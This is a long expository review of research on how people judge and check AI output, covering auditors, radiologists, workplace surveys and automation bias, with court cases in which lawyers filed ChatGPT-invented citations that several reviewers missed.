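| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked rigorous, the AI's evidence changed the auditors' judgments only slightly more than half as much as the specialists' evidence did. Whether the evidence came from the AI or the specialists made no significant difference when the method looked subjective.

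In this experiment the AI was checking the client, a bank, so auditors who doubted the AI ended up closer to the number the bank wanted. Algorithm aversion made them less skeptical of the bank's managers, whom they must question under auditing standards.

The finding is less solid than it looks in the table. The researchers dropped 29 auditors who could not correctly say where the firm's evidence had come from or how the bank had made its estimate. With those auditors included, the effect of the bank's method on the discount is no longer statistically significant. Also, only 4% of the participants had ever worked with an AI system on an audit.

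Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, repeated the basic comparison with 98 audit managers and an insurer's estimate of future claims, but varied how much the specialist's memo explained. When the memo only briefly outlined the work, managers again proposed smaller corrections if it came from an AI than if it came from a human. A fuller memo led managers to rely more on the AI and less on the human specialist, so that the two had about the same influence.

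The label apparently mattered because a manager with a brief memo had little else to go on. Managers relied less on the human specialist once they could see the assumptions behind the specialist's conclusion and found reasons to doubt it. Before that, they had presumably been taking some of it on trust. An AI output can look under-checked or over-checked beside a colleague's work because people weren't examining the colleague's work very closely.

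Later work suggests that part of the discount has to do with auditors' pride. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on advice from human specialists who had relied on AI. Nobody discovered an error in the advice in either experiment. The researchers report in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that auditors who were first asked to think about their weakest skills rated these specialists as less competent and discounted their advice. The discount disappeared when auditors thought about their strongest skills instead. In the second experiment, auditors who had thought about their strongest skills gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did.

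Clients may react differently from auditors. The Wisconsin School of Business reports an experiment in which financial managers received an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies already used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. Managers at companies with less AI trusted the two sources almost equally.

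Research on the general public is split in the same way. Dilek Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people gave a stock-price forecast less weight if they thought a computer had made it. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the reverse in 2019 for several kinds of estimates. But experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered as a result.

Familiarity might explain some of this. The auditors who discounted Amadeus had almost no experience of such systems, whereas the managers who preferred AI evidence worked at companies that used it, and the Greek teachers who deferred most were comfortable with technology. If familiarity does matter, the auditors' aversion may have faded since the experiment, which predates chatbots in offices. But the three groups did different tasks, and none of the studies assigned familiarity at random, so companies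 may have adopted AI because they already trusted it.

### When the label is wrong or missing

Outside experiments, AI text often appears without a label or under a person's name. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tried to separate the effect of the label from that of the writing in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. For each of eight personal-finance problems, they prepared advice with the same facts, numbers and recommendation in three styles: the neutral, analytical prose of an AI assistant, the structured reasoning of a certified planner, and the chattier, experience-based manner of an online forum. Each of 285 American adults then rated four pieces of advice, with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

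Expert-style advice scored better than AI-style advice on nine of ten measures, and on eight of ten when the advice had no label. Correct labels added little. But AI-style advice labelled as an expert's was rated nearly half a standard deviation higher for overall quality than unlabelled AI-style advice. A second paper on the same experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), reports that style influenced a wider range of judgements than labels did, and that an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable.

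An AI label may make readers more careful. In an exploratory analysis, participants distinguished most clearly between the writing styles when the label said AI. But noticing that one text reads better than another is very different from finding a wrong number, and the texts contained no deliberate errors, since every version gave the same advice. The participants were also rating short texts about other people's money.

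The relabelled text is the most relevant part for a workplace, since it resembles a chatbot's paragraph pasted into an analyst's memo. However, the expert's label raised only some of the ratings.

### Radiologists and a machine that is usually better

The Greek teachers saw only wrong marks, while the auditors saw only evidence they had good reason to take seriously. Someone who distrusted all AI output equally would have done well in the first experiment and badly in the second without checking anything. Researchers need to show people both good and bad AI output to find out whether they can tell the difference.

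Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For some readings, the radiologists also saw predictions from CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019 that gives the probability that a patient has each of several conditions. For some readings, they saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert had not used. The researchers scored everyone against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

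CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In simplified form, their model is

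$$\log(\text{final odds})=b\times\log(\text{AI's evidence})+d\times\log(\text{own odds})$$

The AI's evidence here is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if she did not. If someone combined two independent readings correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*.

Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of a condition is 50%, and the AI's evidence favours it by 9 to 1. If the AI's reading were independent of hers, she should move to 90%. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, she moves only to about 64%. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-reliance "automation neglect".

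The radiologists also made a second mistake, which partly works in the other direction. They treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both were looking at the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have the condition, the radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance, and the AI also says 40% because it detected the same shadow. The AI's estimate gives her no new information, so she should stay at 40%. But because 40% is well above the usual 20%, she counts it as further evidence and, with the estimated weights, raises her own estimate to about 47%. This is Goldman's problem of the second analyst who copies the first.

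As a result, AI assistance helped when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when CheXpert's predictions were uncertain. About half the radiologists improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do better to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

The radiologists took about 4% longer over a case when they could see the AI's predictions, so they do not seem to have used it to save effort. Only 16% thought it inaccurate, so they were not especially hostile to it either. But they gave it too little weight overall and too much in the cases where it had little to add. Telling them to be more skeptical of AI would have made the first mistake worse and might not have corrected the second.

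The experiment can't show that the radiologists would have given more weight to a colleague's reading, because none of them received one for comparison. They might well not have, since people also gave too little weight to other people's advice in experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000). Some of what looks like distrust of machines may be people's ordinary attachment to their own opinions.

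### What workers report about themselves

Surveys come closer to everyday office work but are of much lower quality, and two of them seem at first to contradict each other. In CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% of American workers said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (18% usually trust it as it is, and 17% look only when something seems off). Another 40% said they review it every time. But in Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, 77% of workers said they review colleagues' AI-assisted work more carefully than fully human work, and 36% said "much more carefully".

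Both numbers need considerable caution. The first comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,012 employed adults by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs. In the same survey, 59% said they had not used AI tools for work. If only the users answered the question about reviewing, the 35% is based on roughly 400 people. If everyone answered, most of them were describing something they had never done.

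The second survey comes from a website for entrepreneurs that earns some money from affiliate links. The website surveyed 2,078 workers in April 2026 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Of these workers, 89% had used AI at work, compared with 40% in the first survey, so the two surveys reached very different groups of workers.

Both also rely on people's accounts of their own diligence, and "review" can mean anything from a glance to hours of research. Asking about verification gives lower numbers. Founder Reports cites a survey by Clear Spark Digital in which only 17% of more than 2,000 Americans said they always verify information from AI, and fewer than half ever check the sources it gives. The 35% figure may be too low because it counts people who admit to something mildly embarrassing, while the 77% figure is probably too high because it is more flattering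 to the people who gave it.

### Output people request and output they receive

The two surveys cover different situations, so both could be roughly right. The first is about what people do with AI output before they use it, and they probably requested most of that output themselves. The second is about work they receive from someone else. The same worker could skim what a chatbot writes for her but check a colleague's chatbot-written report line by line.

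There are reasons to expect people to check AI outputs less than they check colleagues. A worker who asks a chatbot for a summary usually wants to save time, and checking it properly uses up some of that time. If she passes it on unchecked, someone else may have to fix it. In the Founder Reports survey, 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work from coworkers who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of non-managers. The recipient also has less reason to feel attached to the text than the worker does, since the recipient didn't choose the question or work to get the answer.

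One can also argue the opposite. The person who wrote the prompt knows what she asked for, which documents she supplied and which parts she had to ask for twice, while a recipient sees only the finished page, perhaps with a trusted colleague's name on it.

The survey results don't distinguish between these accounts, because the surveys differ in their samples and wording as well as in whose output they cover. The experiments with teachers, auditors and radiologists don't help much either, because the researchers prepared all the outputs and none of the participants had asked an AI for anything. In a direct test, researchers would plant the same errors in the same AI text, let some people request it and others receive it from a colleague, and compare the detection rates. A third group would receive the text as a colleague's own work, to provide the human baseline.

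If recipients are more careful with AI outputs, that care depends largely on knowing that an AI was involved. In the Resume Now survey, 15% of workers said they had used AI tools privately without telling their manager. Those managers would not have known to check the work more carefully unless they recognised the AI's style.

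## Why do readers miss errors in AI outputs?

Readers miss errors in AI outputs even when they know an AI was involved and have agreed to look for mistakes. Most of the causes researchers have tested would also affect someone reading a colleague's memo. Generative AI makes some of these causes more common, because it can put almost anything into clean, confident prose.

### Polish

Typos and half-finished sentences suggest that an author was in a hurry, so a reader who notices them may check the argument more carefully. An AI tool can remove these signs in seconds without improving the argument.

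Atlassian, which sells software to office teams, ran an experiment on this with 903 office workers. Each reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The researchers had planted two flaws in the proposal. It described a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website when the aim was fewer requests. One group read a rough version, another read a version that AI had polished, and a third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

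| | Rough draft | AI-polished | AI-polished, labelled early draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the missing plan | Baseline | 22% less likely | Not reported |
| Noticed the wrong measure of success | Baseline | 15% less likely | Not reported |
| Willing to give feedback | Baseline | 18% less willing | Back to baseline |
| Rated the draft as highly finalised | About 15% | 37% | 21% |
| Thought the author had put in high effort | About 38% | 64% | 69% |

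(The percentages for the rough draft follow from ratios that Atlassian reports.)

Polish seems to have made the flaws harder to find, but it is hard to say by how much because Atlassian doesn't give the detection rates. A 22% fall could mean that the share of reviewers who found the flaws dropped from 80% to 62%, or from 20% to 16%. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removes the effect, but its figures for the labelled draft cover reviewers' impressions and willingness to comment, not whether they found the flaws. The request for feedback may also have had as much effect as the label. A language model sorted the reviewers' written answers, and Atlassian gives no margins of error.

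Reviewers with the polished version spent 62% longer on it and read 31% more slowly, so they weren't skimming. If that means 31% fewer words per minute, the polished version must also have been about 12% longer ($1.62\times0.69\approx1.12$). Extra words and business jargon may have hidden the flaws more than tidy spelling did. Managers and people over 45 found the flaws about equally often in both versions, perhaps because they already knew what such a proposal should contain.

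A good copy-editor could also make careless work look polished, but copy-editing takes time, and people used to spend that time mostly on work they had thought about. Suppose people once polished 60% of their careful proposals and 20% of their careless ones. Careful proposals were then three times as likely to be polished, so a reader had good reason to check polished work a little less closely. If AI now polishes 95% of both, she can no longer use polish to tell them apart. A reader who keeps her old habits will trust careless work too much.

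The flaws in Atlassian's proposal were there before the AI worked on it. It is less clear whether fluent wording also hides errors that an AI introduces. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### The effort of objecting

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the figure as right or wrong. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, imitating errors that language models had made on such reports. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong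 suggestions.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules on what counts as emissions | 31% |

Anyone can catch a wrong digit by carefully comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch a number that breaks the rules, a reader must understand the rules, for instance that a figure has to cover the whole company. Each screen listed the rules at the bottom, but the participants caught fewer than half of these errors. Random guessing would have caught half, so they weren't just guessing. They had probably found the number in the table and taken that as confirmation.

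They did even worse, at 21%, on a table where the AI's figure was right but they had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Distrusting the AI would not have helped them with that table. Each type of error probably appeared in only one or two of the scored tables, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 82% and 31% is large. A manager who checks the Warsaw memo against its source might well catch €400 million typed for €40 million, but she is more likely to miss that the figure includes beds that hospitals bought as well as those they rented.

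Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the participants who only had to object, and they accepted more errors. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the extra effort. But the participants who had to type corrections also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics.

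The requirement therefore made people less willing to object, but not noticeably worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Some may have looked for the correct value and found that the AI's figure was already right. Fewer objections can still do harm at work, because a missed error might end up in a published report, while a false alarm might take up ten minutes of a colleague's time.

All of this can also happen when a person supplies the figures. Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from research on surveys, where one person sorts answers into categories and a second person, who can see the first person's choices, checks them. Agreeing with a choice takes the checker less effort than working out the category from scratch.

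The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 everyone received, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. It was worth only about 7.5 pence to an average participant, so the result is weak evidence about what a substantial reward would do. Beck and colleagues suspect that many participants were already doing their best.

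### Attitudes to AI

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The published abstract of *Bias in the Loop* describes attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors such as age. Similarly, the Greek teachers who felt confident with technology were among the most inclined to defer to an AI's harsh marks.

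However, skeptics had an advantage in this experiment because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. They also rejected more of the correct ones, which would matter more if errors were rarer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a skeptic catches 75% of errors but rejects 40% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 25%. With four errors in seven figures, as in the experiment, the skeptic is right 69% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. With one error in twenty figures, the skeptic's accuracy falls to 61% and the enthusiast's rises to 74%.

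The skeptic still catches more of the errors in both cases, so an employer who mainly worries about missed errors might prefer her. But the attitudes were not randomly assigned, and skeptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so making people more skeptical might not make them better checkers.

### A tool that is usually right

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, where machines had taken over much of the work of watching instruments. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked students in a flight simulator to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that corrected engine faults but occasionally failed. The students noticed only about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept changing. Students whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all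 of the failures.

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who had an automated aid with students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the problems it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the instruction about two-thirds of the time. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have.

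In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues also separate wrong advice from missing advice, and examine how people respond to the first failure after a run of successes. A chatbot's summary of a contract may fail in either way, by misstating the notice period or by leaving out a penalty clause. A reader who checks every sentence of the summary against the contract will still miss the omitted clause.

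In a 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people neglect an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice doesn't stop it. Most people who review documents at work also have other tasks, so they are more like the students who had three tasks than those who only had to watch.

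The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling it complacency when people miss faults in a reliable system. Someone who has to watch several instruments should look least often at the one that seldom goes wrong, and she will sometimes miss a fault even if she divides her attention perfectly. The same reasoning applies to documents. If one memo in 50 contains a serious error and a proper check takes 20 minutes, a manager who catches every error spends nearly 17 hours checking for each one she finds. If only one memo in 500 has a serious error, she spends about 167 hours. A manager who checks less often as the memos improve may be using her time sensibly, but she will also be out of practice when an error does come.

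Some evidence from outside simulators comes from medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In about a tenth of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

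| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they overstate the harm of the AI's suggestions compared with working alone, because correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists on the other mammograms. These radiologists also deferred to the AI far more than those who saw CheXpert's predictions, perhaps because a single suggested category is easier to accept than the probability CheXpert gave.

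Everyone in Dratsch's experiment saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show that a good start made them less careful. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. The difference had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven, though three suggestions may be too few to form a habit. The evidence that a long run of good output makes people less careful therefore still comes mostly from simulators. A manager probably also becomes less careful when checking the work of an analyst who has been right for ten years.

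### Training and warnings

If readers miss errors because they don't know that AI makes mistakes, a course might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

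Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult conventional references and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had ChatGPT's original recommendations, while the other half had a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had received. They gave credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

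| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

The averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups received the same sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the reasoning scores of the doctors who saw them by about 28 points on each of the other three. Half the advice those doctors received was wrong, which should have made them suspicious.

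Trained doctors can still be misled, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The comparison group also received good advice, so bad advice would probably look less harmful if compared with no advice. The trial was small, and *Trust or Verify?*, its registered protocol, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44.

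Training might fail partly because it teaches people that AI makes mistakes without telling them where the next one is. The evidence on warnings suggests the same. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for a task and distinguished three things that researchers often treat as one: realising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verifying it, and letting it affect a decision.

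People can be skeptical of AI and still not check its outputs. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, researchers made people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before. In a third, 77 people worked with a language model that gave plausible false information, and those who over-relied on the model most sometimes accepted it despite hesitating.

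More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at detecting an AI system's errors when they had descriptions of where it tended to fail. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of 72 AI-trained doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark score and the traffic light. But the result would make sense if the doctors could recognise many of the errors once they knew which cases to examine.

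Readers may also miss errors because they see the AI's answer before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Someone reviewing a finished draft, whether from an AI or a colleague, almost always sees the answer first. People are also known to stay close to the first number they see, even when it is obviously arbitrary.

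### An employer's approval

Many workers now use a chatbot that their employer has chosen and perhaps branded, and they might reasonably assume that somebody has checked its answers. Blanchard and colleagues call such systems organisation-backed AI advisors, a term that also covers the chatbots that companies offer to customers and hospitals to patients. They argue that when an organisation promotes a tool as reliable or already vetted, it invites people to treat the output as checked, which weakens any disclaimer on the same screen.

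It is plausible that workers check an AI system's answers less when their employer backs it, but nobody seems to have measured this. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of organisation-backed systems, and none that settles whether people scrutinise them less than a search engine or a human source. To measure the effect of the backing, researchers could give workers the same wrong answers from a chatbot with and without their employer's name, and record who looked them up. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which participants will do a literature review using AI answers that contain fabricated citations, while the computer logs their attempts to verify them. The experiment will vary time pressure and participants' ability to check, but not the employer's endorsement.

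In 2024 a Canadian tribunal saw no reason why Air Canada's customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, but another page of the website said he couldn't. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the wrong information and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

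Employees are in a somewhat different position, because checking may be part of their job. How much an employer's approval of a chatbot should reassure them depends on what the employer checked. If the company approved the chatbot after testing it on two hundred old questions, employees have good reason to trust it on similar ones. If the IT department checked only whether the chatbot keeps client data private, the department's approval is no evidence that the answers are right. Employees may not know which checks their employer did.

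Organisations also vouch for people. A client may accept a junior consultant's figures because of the firm's reputation. Someone senior at the firm usually reads those figures before the client sees them, whereas a chatbot's answer normally reaches the worker directly.

### What differs when the author is an AI

None of these experiments compared how many errors people caught when the same errors came from a human and from an AI, so separating general causes from AI-specific ones depends partly on argument. Three differences still seem likely to matter.

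A chatbot will fluently explain any answer, including a wrong one. In a large experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. Citing sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. Readers can check an answer against its source, while an explanation may just make the answer feel complete. Human experts can also explain wrong answers persuasively, but it takes them time, and some will admit that they are unsure.

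AI systems also have more uneven abilities than people usually expect. A manager can often assume that an analyst who handles difficult statistics well will copy a total correctly, but the same assumption about a chatbot may be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even people who know their subject may struggle to tell which tasks an AI will do badly. Readers who mostly check the parts that would have been hard for a person may therefore miss errors elsewhere.

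Finally, many people may read text that came from the same model. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on labelling text, in which people who started from a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while people working without suggestions made more random ones. If two reviewers see the same AI suggestion and both accept it, their agreement can make the result look better than it is. A colleague's draft can mislead two reviewers in the same way, but most colleagues draft for far fewer workplaces than a model does.

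## Why do existing chains of review let AI errors through?

Documents at work usually have several readers, so one can catch an error that another missed. AI errors can get past all of them because each reader assumes that somebody else has opened the sources. Court filings offer the clearest evidence. Lawyers already had a duty under Rule 11 and its state equivalents to check what they sign, and when the checking fails, a judge may question everyone involved and publish the answers.

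### A motion that passed four lawyers

In January 2025, a Chicago jury awarded $24 million over brain damage that two children had suffered from lead paint in a flat owned by the Chicago Housing Authority. The judge had not let the Authority's lawyers suggest, without an expert's support, that the lead came from somewhere else, such as the soil. The lawyers, from Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 attorneys, challenged the verdict partly on this ground. Their motion cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case ChatGPT had made up, as an Illinois Supreme Court decision allowing this kind of evidence.

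In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), Judge Thomas Cushing set out who had handled the motion. The Authority's in-house lawyers also reviewed it, according to a Chicago Tribune report quoted by the legal news site Above the Law.

| Reader | What the reader did | Why the reader did not check the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Danielle Malaty, partner | Drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT | Knew that other partners would review her work |
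| Daniel Woods, partner | Received her drafts | Not recorded |
| William O'Connell, appellate specialist | Led the team preparing the motion | Not recorded |
| Larry Mason, lead counsel | Read the final draft for typos and trial facts | Relied on O'Connell, and believed the firm banned AI |
| The Authority's in-house lawyers | Reviewed the draft | Not recorded |

Malaty had been a lawyer for eleven years and had written about the use of AI in legal work. She told the court she knew ChatGPT could hallucinate, but not that it could invent a whole case with a citation. Mason said that nobody, including himself, expected him to check more than 50 cases. He planned to read them when he prepared to argue the motion. He didn't have to look at the document again to sign it, because his assistant filed it from a template that already contained his signature.

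From July 2023, the firm's written policy banned AI use unless the IT department and the firm's leadership had approved it. On 12 March 2025, five days before the lawyers filed the motion, a new policy required anyone using AI to review its output "meticulously". Malaty used AI despite the ban, and Mason, the last reviewer, told the court that because of the ban he'd had no reason to suspect an invented case. As Cushing describes the two policies, neither made a particular person responsible for looking up the cited cases.

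An attentive reader might have caught *Mack* without looking it up, because the motion attributed the decision to the Supreme Court but cited a volume of decisions by the state's lower appeal court.

The children's lawyer searched for the case and reported in May that it did not exist. The firm apologised, and in July Mason told the judge three times that the problem was limited to one case. The children's lawyer then went through the rest of the motion and found 14 places where it misstated the decisions it cited. One was a claim that a court had cut an excessive award, when the court had refused to cut a $12 million one.

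Cushing ordered the firm to pay the other side's lawyers $49,500 and Mason to pay them $10,000. The total covers the 59.5 hours the children's lawyer had spent on the problem, at $1,000 an hour. The judge also struck out two parts of the motion, so the Authority lost its arguments about other sources of lead and about the size of the award. Malaty paid nothing in this case, because the Illinois rule applies only to the person who signs. She had already lost her job, and another judge had fined her $10 for about a dozen invalid citations in a different case.

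Mason argued that it was implausible to expect him to read every case his partners cited. Cushing replied that a reasonable inquiry would at least include reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute of the trial, and that a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it even if he has given up control of it. Cushing's minimum suggests that a busy reviewer should start with the previously unmentioned source that most helps the argument. Cushing was more troubled that Mason and the firm had 58 days between learning about *Mack* and the July hearing, and apparently nobody used them to read the other cases.

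The firm blamed AI for only two of the false citations in the three motions. Nobody has explained the others. If people made those mistakes, the firm's reviewers missed human errors too.

### Three rounds of machine review

A lawyer who works alone can rely on software much as other lawyers rely on their partners. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, filed a brief in a New York federal court for Affable Avenue, the defendant in a trademark suit, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

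In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla tried to work out how this had happened. Feldman said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

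Feldman suggested that the checking programs had introduced the errors. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never verified them. But even if his explanation was true, he had little reason to trust the process. He had told another lawyer that his tools could not verify citations to Westlaw, a major commercial database of American cases. He could have used Westlaw at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time. Adding more automated reviews does little to catch invented cases if none of them reliably compares the citations with the decisions.

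Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the same lawsuit, wrote to Feldman about the false citations two days after the brief was filed. Feldman asked him to check a corrected version, and MacMull refused. When Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman's reply included a quotation that did not appear in the decision he cited. It came from an article about the dangers of ChatGPT in legal work, published on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago case. A later brief cited another case that did not exist.

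In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on whether it had done anything wrong. She found Feldman had acted in bad faith, and stressed that he had kept filing unchecked citations after several warnings. In October she ordered him to pay MacMull $38,877.59 for the work of exposing the errors. According to the National Law Review (2026), she reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report each other's false citations.

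In both cases, the person who caught the errors was outside the chain of review that produced the document and had a professional reason to look closely. Most office documents never reach an opponent who would check them. If the Warsaw memo cites an invented trade report, no rival firm will try to find that report.

### What a list of 2,334 decisions leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material in filings. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the count had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

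Most of the American entries in the database involve people who had no chain of review. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and only 587 involved lawyers. Many lawyers don't have a chain of review either. Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 American cases involving lawyers or their staff up to October 2025. About half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. The Chicago motion, with its succession of partners, is therefore unusual in the database, although it is closer to how large organisations work.

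A filing appears in the *AI Hallucination Cases* database only if somebody noticed the problem, a court discussed it and Charlotin found the decision. Charlotin explains that the database does not track all fake citations. An invented case goes unrecorded if a junior lawyer catches it before filing, or if nobody ever catches it. The database therefore can't show how often legal review catches errors or what share of AI-assisted filings contain them. Entries range from warnings to heavy penalties, and a few involve only suspected AI use.

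Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That may well be right for fake citations, which a stranger can expose in a minute, but it is harder to know how common errors are when they take longer to expose.

### Everyone leaves the sources to someone else

Malaty relied on the people who would read the motion after her, and Mason relied on those who had read it before him. The same thing happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first brought wide attention to fake citations. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the result after reading it for flow and grammar. The colleague checked none of the cases because he trusted the lawyer, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. The judge held that both had abandoned their "gatekeeping role".

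Late drafts make this worse. Keckley (2026) reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge sanctioned only two of them, after the local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Adding reviewers can even weaken a chain. Suppose a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will look catches 60% of errors. If four reviewers each relax because of the other three, and each catches only 15%, together they catch about 48% even if their misses are independent ($1-0.85^4\approx 0.48$). The general idea has some experimental support. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews using an automated aid in a flight simulator made about as many errors as people working alone.

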